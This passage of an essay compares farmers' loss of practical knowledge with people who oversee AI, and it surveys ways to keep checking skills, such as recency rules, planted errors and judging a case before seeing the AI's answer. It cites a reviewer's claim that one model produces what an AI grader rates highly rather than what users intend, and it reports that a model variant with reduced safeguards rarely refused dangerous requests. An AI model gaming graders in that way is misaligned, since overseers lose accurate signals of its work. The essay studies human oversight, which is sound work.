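The World Economic Forum article describes a hypothetical lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them, and raises the question of when this lawyer would lose the feel for a strategic omission. The article has no measurements, but omissions are plausibly hard for a reviewer to catch, because a reviewer reads what is on the page, while someone drafting a contract has to think of everything that should be there. The accountants at AccComp also failed to notice that a step had not been done.

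The knowledge can also come from other sources. The vets had their training, most of the Swedish robot owners said the data had taught them more about individual cows, and programmers who asked an AI only about concepts learned about as much as those who worked without one. Organisations can also divide up the job. Gaube and colleagues describe "systemic oversight", in which someone watches results across many cases and can notice a model getting worse without having handled any of those cases. Totals can mislead, though, because errors in individual cases may cancel out, as they can in a yield map.

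A weaker version of the premise still holds. People can get the knowledge in other ways, but someone has to organise and pay for them, whereas farmers who milked in a parlour observed their cows in the course of the work.

AI's recent progress is the strongest reason to doubt the last premise, that human checks still matter. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can add errors and biases of their own, and that some oversight may be beyond human ability. In Gan and Gan's model, reviewers' expertise added almost nothing alongside the best automated checker.

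### Learning how an AI behaves

In Warangal, farmers struggled to learn about cotton seed because its effects varied, they could not tell what was in the packet, and brands changed faster than anyone could test them. All three conditions have counterparts in AI.

AI models can give different answers to the same question when it is presented differently. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two research proposals was better, and swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability a model gave by up to 25 percentage points. So an overseer who sees a model judge one case well can't assume it would do so again if the case were laid out differently. But an overseer can run the same request twenty times in an afternoon, while a cotton farmer has to wait a year for another harvest. Testing a model is quick as long as somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

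A model's name is also an imperfect guide to how it will behave. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of one OpenAI model that shared a core but had different safeguards. One early variant, with some safeguards switched off, rarely refused a certain kind of dangerous request. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, and the change came before release, so it is not evidence that customers saw a change. Users can also alter a model's performance themselves. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, agreed with experts on 48% of the pairs in TASTE at its low effort setting and 60% at its highest, so two colleagues who have both tried it may have had quite different experiences.

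New models also arrive quickly. Baig and colleagues tested 19 that came out between October 2025 and August 2026, including five successive versions of Claude Opus. A new version may be worse at something overseers had stopped worrying about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presented that model as better than its predecessors at deciding what to do when instructions are ambiguous. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that its successor solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI was promoting a product, and Mowshowitz is a single reviewer, though one who also reports mostly negative feedback from others. If both are right, anyone who had stopped checking for misread instructions would have to resume.

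These conditions make it harder to learn about the AI, but not about the work. A doctor's knowledge of a patient doesn't go out of date when a company releases a new model. This may help explain why, in the programming experiment, success rose with skill in Python but not detectably with experience of AI agents. If so, overseers have more reason to keep up their knowledge of the work than to study the behavior of a model that will soon be replaced.

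### Feedback, and the many ways to be wrong

A farmer who acts on a bad yield map loses money, and learns the true size of the harvest when selling the grain. Many people who oversee AI don't bear the losses from their mistakes and have no similar check on their work. If a grader lets a wrong mark through, the student is harmed, and the grader may never hear about it. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that pays for only part of the harm keeps less skill among its reviewers. In this respect, the farm evidence probably understates the risk from AI, because farmers have better feedback and stronger reasons to learn from it.

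The contrast in feedback between farming and overseeing AI isn't complete. A programmer whose code crashes gets feedback within seconds, although subtle failures don't cause a crash. A farmer who sprays against a disease that was never there sees a healthy crop and doesn't learn that the spraying was unnecessary.

Farm tools also fail in fewer ways than AI systems do. A yield monitor measures one quantity, and a short table can list most of the ways it goes wrong. An AI can produce a contract, a program or a research plan, and nobody can list all the ways one of those might be bad.

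The AI's work is usually well presented, too. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The comparison favours the human researchers somewhat, since their ideas had already led to published work. But an overseer who judged AI work by its polish would make a mistake much like the precision trap, in which people take fine detail for accuracy.

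Other differences make the farm evidence less worrying for AI oversight. Many overseers have less situated knowledge to lose. A farmer may work the same land for thirty years, while a grader of AI answers sees most of them once and mainly needs general expertise, which people can partly learn from courses and books. An overseer can also ask an AI to explain its work, which a farmer can't do with a yield monitor, though the AI's explanation may be wrong.

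### When the AI is better than its overseer

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system far outscored general physicians. The system uses several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. On very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If an AI knows so much more than the doctor overseeing it, the doctor's knowledge may no longer be worth preserving for oversight.

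On the hard cases, a generalist could easily do harm. A doctor who replaced the AI's answer whenever the two disagreed would lower accuracy from 83% to 36%. Suppose a more selective doctor reviews 100 cases and corrects 30% of the 17 that the AI gets wrong, which saves about five patients from a wrong diagnosis. Overturning just over 6% of the AI's 83 correct answers would undo that gain. As with the alerts about sick cows, the good cases greatly outnumber the bad ones, so even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit.

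However, the comparison left out the specialists and teams to whom hospitals normally give such difficult cases, an objection Park (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24. Physicians without textbooks or internet searches got only 22% of the 304 hard cases right, so the cases were far beyond a generalist's ordinary work. The result is weak evidence about whether a specialist could catch the AI's remaining errors.

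The benchmark was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. On a ward, somebody has to notice that a patient looks much worse than the notes suggest, or that a test result belongs to someone else. These problems are similar to the mud in the potato record, and a doctor who is worse than the AI at diagnosis could still be better at catching them.

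### When a machine can check the machine

For some work, a computer can check every step, so nobody needs to trust either the AI or a human reviewer. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that allows this kind of checking. Someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it.

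The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that it proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and several independent checkers accepted the proof itself. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these checkers took less than half an hour. No human had to follow each step, so the check would have been just as reliable if people had lost the ability to do so.

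People still had to make sure that the computer was checking the right statement, because a proof checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong one. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.

They also had to worry about whether the checkers were reliable. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's core checking program and other checkers, after AI models became very good at finding them. One response was to build checkers that come with a proof of their own reliability. Breitner had just created one, and the community used it to check the Riemann proof.

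Most work has no checker like Lean, because nobody can state exactly what would count as getting it right. Software tests cover only part of what the code should do, so code can pass them and still be wrong. A second AI is less reliable than Lean because it can be wrong about what it reads. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

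### Judging work that has no exact test

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, distinguishes tasks with a numerical result that anyone can verify from the work of deciding which numbers are worth improving. AI is already good at some of the measurable tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten measurable failures in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy, and the best methods reduced them significantly.

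TASTE tests something closer to deciding what is worth doing. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have done so 77% of the time.

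Models released after Fable 5 did no better. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by ten points, so the results are weak evidence of which model is best. But none of the models came close to the researchers' estimated 77%.

Fable 5 disagreed with the researchers more often when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It agreed with them on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18. Models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. This would be a good example of a subtle failure, because choosing the proposal that best answers the question looks sensible to someone who doesn't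 know what makes research worthwhile.

The experts' advantage is less certain than the gap between 60% and 77% suggests. Before they discussed the proposals, and counting all their judgments rather than only the confident ones, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

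The answers marked correct in TASTE are also researchers' opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right. People find it hard to learn good judgement when results come slowly or never. TASTE can't show whether they would lose that judgement by delegating research to AI.

### Kinds of work, from the closest to farming to the furthest

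The comparison with farming is **strong** for work in which people need to know a particular case and may not find out for a long time that they missed something:

- Overseeing an AI that changes a program the same team has maintained for years. The team knows why odd parts of the code exist, and a harmful change can pass every test.
- Caring for the same patients, or teaching the same pupils, while an AI writes the notes and plans. People who know them can notice a change that never got into the record.
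- Keeping a client's accounts when the rules give little practical guidance and errors build up over years, as they did at AccComp.

It is **weak** where general expertise matters more than knowledge of the case, or where people can learn the standard without doing all the work:

- Judging research proposals. Feedback is as slow as on a farm, or slower, but experts often disagree and nobody has measured the effect of delegation.
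- Looking for growths in a colonoscopy. The skill needs practice, but each patient is usually new to the doctor, and studies of skill after exposure to AI have disagreed.
- Diagnosing illness from a complete written case. An AI may do much better than a generalist, and the main human contribution may be to check that the written case is true.
- Grading tests against a sample solution. A newcomer can learn from the solution, although unusual answers still call for someone who knows the subject.

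It is **absent** where anyone can check the result exactly:

- Checking the steps of a formal proof. Deciding whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean still takes expertise.
- Improving a score that everyone has good reason to trust. Deciding whether the score measures the right thing belongs with the judgement of research proposals.

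## Farm practices that have kept practical knowledge in use

If people lose knowledge because they no longer do the work, they need another reason to keep using it. Some farmers have one because they save seed, adapt or build their own machines, or test advice on strips of their own land. Researchers have measured what some of these farmers know, but there is little evidence that other practices help keep knowledge in use.

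### Rice and cotton in the same villages

Cotton growers in Warangal struggled to learn about their seed, but many of them knew their rice well. In *Cultivating Knowledge*, Flachs (2016) compared the two crops using surveys and fieldwork conducted between 2012 and 2014. The table also includes organic cotton growers from other villages.

| | Rice | Bt cotton | Organic cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average years of experience with a seed | 4.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
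| Choices that were first plantings | 21% | 49% | Not given |
| What growers of the most common seed said about it | 97% said the grain was thin | 51% said the bolls were large | 46% said large, 46% said medium |

Grain thickness is an easier question than boll size because it has only two possible answers. Ripening time, which the survey sorted into four ranges, is a fairer comparison. Among seeds with at least ten growers, 60% or more of the growers chose the same ripening range for four of the five kinds of rice, but agreed on boll size for only two of the ten cotton brands.

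Agreement doesn't prove that the farmers were right, and they did not do better with rice than with cotton on every measure. In 2013, they correctly recalled 57% of the previous year's seed choices for each crop. A year later, they recalled 53% of their seed choices for rice and 41% for cotton.

Learning about rice was easier partly because the seeds stayed the same. BPT 5204, a variety developed in 1986, was still among the favourites. Farmers chose among far fewer kinds, and shops sold them in plain sacks without brand names. One group told Flachs they had planted much the same rice for about 20 years.

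Farmers also had more contact with rice than with cotton. They ate some of it, sold some and often saved seed for the next year. Before replanting, they ran their hands through the seed to look for damaged or uneven grains. They had reason to care about taste, ripening time and pest resistance as well as yield. One farmer, eating a high-yielding variety with evident disgust, called it "just substance". With cotton, they cared almost entirely about yield. Edge Effects' *Farmers Living and Dying by Cotton Seeds in India* reports that the best predictor of which cotton seed a farmer chose was seeing it in a neighbour's field.

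The exception was hybrid rice, about 9% of the rice choices, which farmers knew relatively little about. They rarely ate it and relied on outside experts to tell them how to grow it. This suggests that it matters whether farmers handle, use and choose the seed themselves, and that rice is not simply an easier crop to understand.

The surveys are good evidence of a difference in knowledge, but they covered only three seasons and did not test whether knowing more about rice improved harvests. Average yields of the popular rice varieties did not differ significantly, so the knowledge may have been more useful for getting the right taste, price or ripening time. Saving seed takes work. Its quality falls as unwanted types build up, and many farmers bought fresh seed by the third replanting.

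### Organic cotton and learning by instruction

The organic growers had more than twice as much experience with their cotton seed as the Bt growers, but they agreed only slightly more about its traits. They belonged to programmes that taught them to farm without synthetic chemicals or genetically modified seed. The programmes supplied most of their cotton seed, nearly all of it from two brands. A farmer who asked for one of these brands might find it sold out.

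Flachs argues that these farmers had little reason to study seeds they could not really choose. The programmes also gave them loans, equipment and other help, so a poor harvest was less of a disaster. If this is right, years of experience are not enough to build knowledge unless people also have decisions to make with it.

Another explanation is that boll size varies with soil, weather and fertiliser, so farmers who disagreed might all have been describing their own plants correctly. The organic growers also tended to be poorer and have worse land, partly because the programmes sought out such farmers. But they had not lost interest in seeds generally. In villages in one programme, Prakruti, farmers chose saved seed in 134 of 157 rice and sorghum choices. Most of these were local heirloom varieties that farmers had saved for an average of ten years.

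A few farmers in each programme kept experimenting with cotton as well. They worked closely with the organisers and adapted the methods to local conditions, and their neighbours copied them. One of them, P. Mahesh, joked that the organisers had "sucked my knowledge out with a straw". Others grew genetically modified cotton alongside the organic crop, sometimes against the rules. Flachs thinks growing both helped them keep their skills because they could compare more seeds and methods.

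Several programmes taught farmers integrated pest management, which combines methods such as watching for pests and using traps to reduce spraying, but the teaching often had no lasting effect once the instructors left. In one village, farmers stopped the day the instructors left, mainly because Bt cotton achieved many of the same goals with much less effort. In another, farmers carried on because a charity kept helping them and let them find easier ways to do it. A farmer named Yakub persuaded nearly fifty others to try the method but later gave it up because Bt cotton cost less overall. His decision may have been sensible, but it removed a reason for him to watch for insects.

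In a separate article on two failed interventions and one successful one in Telangana cotton farming, Flachs argues that a programme succeeds when farmers can fit it to their own idea of good farming. Flachs bases this explanation on ethnography of these three cases and does not measure the effect of giving farmers more freedom.

Organic growers had much lower average yields under this arrangement, though some of the gap probably came from their poorer land. They could afford this because funders and customers covered part of the cost. A smallholder without that support would be taking a much larger risk.

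### Adapting precision tools

Farmers who can't choose how a machine works may still be able to change how they use it. *Deliberative assembling* (Higgins, van der Velden and colleagues, 2023) calls this tinkering. In its case studies from Australia, the Netherlands and France, farmers tried to combine their own priorities, routines and experience with what the tools required, such as relying on commercial advice or committing to one company's products.

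Farmers' tinkering took three forms: disconnection, experimentation and trial-and-error, and trade-offs and compromises. A farmer might keep the yield maps but ignore the automatic fertiliser recommendation, try several settings until a sprayer works well on a slope, or accept a less suitable program because the local dealer can fix it.

To adapt a tool, a farmer has to notice where it doesn't suit the farm and work out why, and overseeing AI takes much the same ability. The Swedish farmer who added washing-up liquid when cleaning the robot's teat cups was tinkering in this way. So are the Dutch "cyborg farmers" described by van der Velden and colleagues when they weigh data against what they see and feel in the field.

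Tinkering may be more a result of practical knowledge than a cause of it, since farmers who already understand their machines are probably more willing to change them. The case studies show what farmers do but don't measure whether tinkering helps them catch errors.

Who does the tinkering also affects who learns from it. Higgins and colleagues found that farmers depended on agronomists, advisers, machinery dealers and discussion groups to make the tools workable. A dealer who corrects a setting without explaining it learns from the problem, but the farmer may not. Several people can learn from the problem if the farmer takes it to a discussion group.

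The main drawback of these practices is the time they take. A farmer who works alone may have little to spare, while a large farm can give the work to an employee, who then gains most of the knowledge.

### Machines that farmers help to build

Some farmers design their own tools. Farm Hack, a network that began in the United States, brings together farmers, engineers and programmers and shares their designs online. L'Atelier Paysan, a French cooperative, develops machines with farmers, publishes the plans and runs workshops where farmers learn to build them. Arguelles Caouette, in a master's thesis on the cooperative, connects its work with free and open-source software, which anyone may inspect and change.

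Someone who has built a weeding machine knows how its parts fit together and has a good idea of what to check when it goes wrong. Open plans also help the next owner. Access to a digital tool's code would let a farmer trace a strange recommendation back through the calculation.

According to ISRF's *Digital farms, tinkering farmers, and enlightened hackers*, farmers have begun to crack the software in their equipment and build their own data platforms, and they have played a leading role in the American campaign for the right to repair. But the text describes a planned research project, which set out to test whether farmers were at the forefront of such activism.

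*Tinkering for soil care* (Kefi, Dubois and Rizzo, 2024) examines how farmers modify their equipment, a subject few researchers have studied. The hope that building tools makes farmers better at overseeing them is therefore reasonable but not backed by a measured effect. Farmers who build tools also learn mostly about machines. Welding a weeder won't teach them to recognise a sick crop, though using it slowly between the rows might.

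Building a machine can cost less than buying one, but it takes days of work, a workshop and some skill with metal or electronics. Someone also has to make sure the machine is safe. A farmer can build a simple implement more easily than a combine harvester.

### Testing the software with a check strip

A farmer can test a fertiliser prescription by leaving some strips of the field, called check strips, at the usual rate and comparing them with neighbouring strips that get the prescribed rate. A farmer who follows the prescription across the whole field never finds out what would have happened without it. An unsprayed strip can test a disease warning in the same way.

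The steps are simple:

1. Mark out pairs of neighbouring strips in different parts of the field, each at least as wide as the spreader and the combine need.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide which strip gets the usual rate and which gets the prescription, so that the slope or soil doesn't always favour one of them.
3. Treat both strips the same in every other way.
4. Harvest one full width of the combine from the middle of each strip and weigh the grain.
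5. Subtract the yield at the usual rate from the yield with the prescription, and compare the results across all the pairs.

Suppose a wheat farmer does this with six pairs and gets the following yields, in tonnes per hectare.

| Pair | Usual rate | Prescription | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 9.3 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 8.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 8.9 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 8.8 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 9.1 | +0.4 |
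| 6 | 8.8 | 8.9 | +0.1 |
| Average | 8.77 | 8.97 | +0.2 |

The farmer would have concluded that the software added 0.7 tonnes per hectare if there had been only the first pair of strips, and that it lost 0.3 if there had been only the second. Yields on neighbouring strips differ even when the strips are treated the same, because of soil, wheel tracks and pests, and a single pair doesn't show how large those differences usually are.

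The differences within the six pairs have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the standard error of their average, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is 0.4 ÷ √6, or 0.16. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.2 to a gain of about 0.6. The trial therefore hasn't shown that the prescription is better, though it may well be.

If the true gain were 0.2, the farmer would need about 25 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard one-sided test. Few farmers could fit that many into one field. The farmer could instead run six pairs a year for about four years, though changes in the weather or the software would make the results harder to combine.

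A farmer may not need that much certainty. If the prescription costs no more than the usual rate, following it would be a reasonable bet after six pairs. If it requires much more fertiliser, a possible gain of 0.2 tonnes may not cover the cost.

The strips could also give the farmer practice in judging crops by eye. Before harvest, the farmer could walk along each pair and write down which strip looks likely to yield more. Someone who was only guessing would get all six pairs right about once in 64 attempts. Repeating this over several seasons would test whether the farmer could still judge a crop without the software.

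### What trials on working farms can detect

*Establishing the precision and robustness of farmers' crop experiments* (Marchant, Rudolph and colleagues, 2019) examined trials on six English wheat fields. The table covers the four where farmers used ordinary combines with yield monitors. All figures are in tonnes per hectare.

| What the farmer compared | Layout | Difference from the standard treatment | Standard error | Standard error if every reading counted as independent |
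|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two varieties | One on each side of the field | −0.48 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Phosphorus rates | Alternate rows with none | +0.45 to +0.98 | 0.27 to 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Nitrogen rates | Sets of neighbouring rows | −0.93 and +0.40 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Fungicides | Treatments changed within rows, in six blocks | 0.00 and +0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The last column shows how easily a farmer could be misled. A combine may take hundreds of readings in one strip, but they come from neighbouring ground and the same pass of the machine, so they tend to be high or low together. In the variety trial, treating them as independent makes the difference look almost ten times its standard error, while the proper analysis puts it at 2.3 times. That still passes the usual significance test, which requires 1.96.

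But one side of the field might already have been better land. When Marchant and colleagues allowed for a steady trend across the field, the standard error rose to 0.32. A difference of 0.48 would be only 1.5 times that, too little to rule out chance. Allowing for a trend had little effect on the trials that repeated treatments across the field.

Some fields and yield monitors gave more variable readings than others, so the table doesn't compare the layouts fairly. The researchers therefore recalculated the errors as though every field had varied as much as the one in the nitrogen trial. Changing treatments within rows was still the most precise, with a standard error of 0.03. Repeated strips had errors of 0.11 to 0.14, and the split field had an error of 0.07, partly because of its large area. But that last figure assumes that the two sides would have yielded the same under the same treatment.

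Marchant and colleagues recommend at least ten rows of the standard treatment, with one along at least one side of each test area. Farmers should check old yield maps for existing patterns and avoid using the same field every year, in case the effects of the last trial persist. They also need a statistician to check the analysis. Weighing each strip and treating it as one result, as in the worked example, avoids counting every reading as separate evidence, but it doesn't correct a bad layout.

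Farmers have good reason to run their own trials despite these difficulties. In one earlier study the researchers cite, the best nitrogen rate varied by more than 100 kilograms per hectare within a 4-hectare area of wheat, so a recommendation based on small plots elsewhere could be badly wrong for a particular field.

These measurements show how well a trial can detect a difference in yield, but not whether running trials makes a farmer better at spotting problems. *On-Farm Experimentation and Disease Management* comes closer to studying what growers learn. The researchers interviewed participants in eight Tasmanian vineyards before and after trials of ways to manage botrytis, a rot that can cost the local industry 20% to 30% of the processed value in a severe season. They followed an approach from *On-Farm Experimentation to Transform Global Agriculture* (Lacoste, Cook and colleagues, 2022),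 in which researchers and others help farmers run trials that inform the farmers' own decisions. Interviews can show what growers think they learned, but they don't test whether the growers' judgement improved.

Trials also don't help farmers who ignore the results. Flachs found that Telangana's cotton growers often planted several kinds of seed to compare them, then chose the next year's seed without using what they had seen.

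### Who can afford to experiment

Farmers lose little grain by leaving check strips if the usual rate is nearly as good as the prescription. If each strip in the worked example is 24 metres wide and 400 metres long, the six check strips cover 5.8 hectares. The farmer then gives up about 1.2 tonnes of wheat if the prescription adds 0.2 tonnes per hectare, but gains grain if the usual rate is better.

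More extreme trials cost more. In the English nitrogen trial, cutting the rate by 60 kilograms per hectare reduced the wheat yield by 0.93 tonnes per hectare. Farmers can learn a lot from such a large difference, but may not want to lose that much wheat on much of their land.

The bigger burden is often time at harvest. If weighing each strip took ten minutes, twelve strips would take two hours, perhaps on one of the few dry days. The English farmers also had help from scientists and companies, with funding from an industry body and the government. Their trials show what farmers can do with this kind of support, which many don't have.

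Debt can be an obstacle too. Visser told Smith that many farmers owe so much for tractors and other machinery that they find it hard to try anything else. He also said that smallholders receive far less investment in digital farming than medium-sized and large farms. Growers of less common crops, who are disadvantaged by the precision divide that Visser and colleagues describe, have more reason to test their software but may lack a good yield monitor to test it with.

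The twelve strips in the example would cover about 28 acres, while the median cotton-growing household in Warangal had 2 acres of cotton. Six neighbours could instead each plant one small pair of strips and compare the results. Differences between their farms would make the average less certain, but they would share the work and the risk. They would all have to test the same advice, so this would not work with personalised prescriptions.

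## Ways of keeping checking skills in aviation, nuclear power and AI-assisted work

Farmers decide for themselves whether to leave check strips, and many can't spare the time. US regulators, by contrast, bar airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators from the job unless they have done it recently.

### Required practice

eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, forbids an airline to use a pilot who hasn't made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. The pilot must make them in the type of aircraft they will be flying or in an approved simulator.

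Most pilots meet this minimum just by going to work. Relief pilots on international flights often don't, and Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator landings as a routine chore for them. A pilot who has let the 90 days run out must not only catch up on landings but also complete a session supervised by a senior pilot, called a check airman, that includes an engine failure during takeoff and an instrument approach in the poorest conditions the rules allow.

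The rule for power-reactor operators requires much more time. Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. That is 56 or 60 hours, roughly a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short, whether for one quarter or several, must work at least 40 hours under supervision before returning, including a complete tour of the plant. At reactors that don't generate power, such as research reactors, the minimum is four hours a quarter to keep the licence active and six hours to return.

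An operator could work all those shifts without seeing a serious fault, so the rules also require rehearsals. They list 27 operations and faults, and operators rehearse those that apply to their plant. They do 12 of them every year, including startup, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years. Those 15 include a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunction in an automatic control system, the two closest to the problem of an overseer who has to notice that a machine is wrong.

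Nuclear plant operators can rehearse on a simulator if it behaves like their plant and has a similar layout of controls. They can also use the real control panel for an emergency exercise, but then they may only talk through what they would do. The rules require checks on performance as well as attendance. Every operator takes an operating test each year, and the plant must keep the results. Operators who do badly can go into faster retraining.

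These requirements may change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned to propose revised licensing rules in April 2026 (*The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026), but the regulations still contained the shift minimum in August.

### Which skills fade

Three landings in 90 days will help only with the skills used in landing. In a 2014 simulator study that Gan and Gan cite, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who relied on automation kept their control skills, such as holding a height and heading, better than the cognitive skills they needed for manual flight. Those cognitive skills include keeping track of where the aircraft is and deciding what to do next.

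A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues similarly found that, across many kinds of work, people who stopped practising lost skill faster on cognitive tasks, and on tasks that demanded accuracy, than on physical ones. The landing rule may therefore help most with physical skills, which would have lasted best anyway, although pilots also have to make decisions while landing. Noticing and explaining a subtle failure are cognitive skills, so an overseer of AI would need to practise working out what is happening in a case as well as carrying out routine steps.

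Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. According to Gan and Gan's summary, recent practice predicted performance more strongly than total flying experience or time since flight school. In a 2010 simulator study, Ebbatson and colleagues also linked manual handling to recent flying. Long experience may therefore not make up for a lack of recent practice, which is a problem for any organisation that relies on people who learned the job before automation.

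Both studies compared pilots who had practised different amounts, but the pilots may also have flown different routes and aircraft. The studies tested flying by hand, so they don't show whether pilots with more practice were better at noticing the automation's mistakes.

In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in training and ordinary flights. According to Gan and Gan, an audit three years later by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at manual flight. The agency also had limited ability to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it could hardly tell whether its advice had worked.

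AccComp, the accounting firm that lost its skill with fixed assets, made much the same mistake by encouraging training without requiring or testing it. An employer that uses AI could keep better records, since software can log whether somebody had the assistant open. But people can get round this by using AI on another device, and some of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI when they weren't supposed to.

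### Planted errors

An organisation can plant known errors in ordinary work to test whether people can find them, which records of practice don't show. Airport X-ray machines, for example, can add a fake weapon to the image of a passenger's bag and then display whether the screener caught it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, proposes the same for people who oversee AI. It calls the planted errors canaries and suggests that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

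Planted errors also give reviewers of good AI work something to find. Without them, reviewers find almost nothing, like the farmer checking cows that the alarm didn't flag. Suppose a reviewer checks 2,000 AI-written records a month and two of them, or one in 1,000, contain serious errors. If a colleague adds 20 records with planted errors, about one record in 92 contains an error.

If the reviewer finds 14 of the 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. A month of planted errors can therefore expose a reviewer who finds almost nothing, but it could easily miss a modest decline. Finding 70 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 60% to 78%, but planting 100 a month would put an error in about one record in 21, which is very different from the reviewer's normal work. If the colleague planted errors only during an annual test, and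 the reviewer knew, the result could make ordinary checking look better than it is.

Scoring false alarms is harder in live work than in a separate test. When the reviewer flags a record that nobody tampered with, the flag may be a false alarm or the record may contain one of the two real errors, and somebody has to find out which. Somebody must also remove the planted errors that the reviewer misses before those errors do harm.

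The hardest part is making the planted errors resemble real ones. Anybody can change a date or delete a paragraph, but imitating the mud in the potato record would require knowing which ground is too poor for a heavy yield. In a hospital, the person planting the error might have to choose a drug dose that would be normal for most patients but wrong for the patient in question. To test situated knowledge, an organisation needs at least one person who still has it. Once everyone has lost it, the planted errors will probably be generic, and people may score well on them while missing the errors that matter.

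Dissanayake and colleagues used planted defects to show how often confident programmers miss errors, but they didn't test whether planting errors improves checking. A trial to test this would plant errors for some reviewers or baggage screeners but not others, then compare how well both groups did on a separate set of cases. Mitchell and colleagues report no such trial for people who oversee AI agents.

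### Redesigning work with AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose much more than planted errors. They want developers to change what overseers see and when, and employers to change training, schedules and jobs. They took most of these ideas from earlier research on automation and design, and did not test the combined changes themselves.

One proposal is for the overseer to record a judgement before seeing the AI's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people who see an AI's decision before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. Judging first also keeps the overseer in practice and leaves a record that others can check later. In a weaker version, people decide whether and when to look at the AI's answer. They can still work unaided, but a busy person may never do so.

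Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer takes time. Suppose a case takes 10 minutes to do unaided and checking the AI's answer takes 2. An overseer who judged every case first would spend 12 minutes on each, longer than if there were no AI. Judging first on a random tenth of cases would bring the average to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12, or 3 minutes, which is 50% more than checking alone but 70% less than doing every case by hand. The selection has to be random because people would otherwise tend to pick the easy cases.

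Research on anchoring gives good reason to expect better decisions in cases that people judge before seeing the AI's answer, but it doesn't show that they would keep their skill over several years. People may also dislike working this way. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance.

They also propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Doctors in the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies kept doing some examinations unaided, but neither study compared them with doctors who always used AI, so it remains unclear whether the unaided work protected anyone's skill.

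Practice can use simulated or past cases. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 medical education review by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. A hospital could similarly set exercises using old scans whose diagnosis is known. For each task, someone has to check whether the exercises cover the variety of cases in ordinary work.

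Rotation, breaks and shifts mainly deal with tiredness. Moving people between jobs may keep them alert, but it could also stop them from getting to know a particular patient, client or program well enough to notice when something is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues mention rotating people between doing the same task with and without AI, which would avoid this problem.

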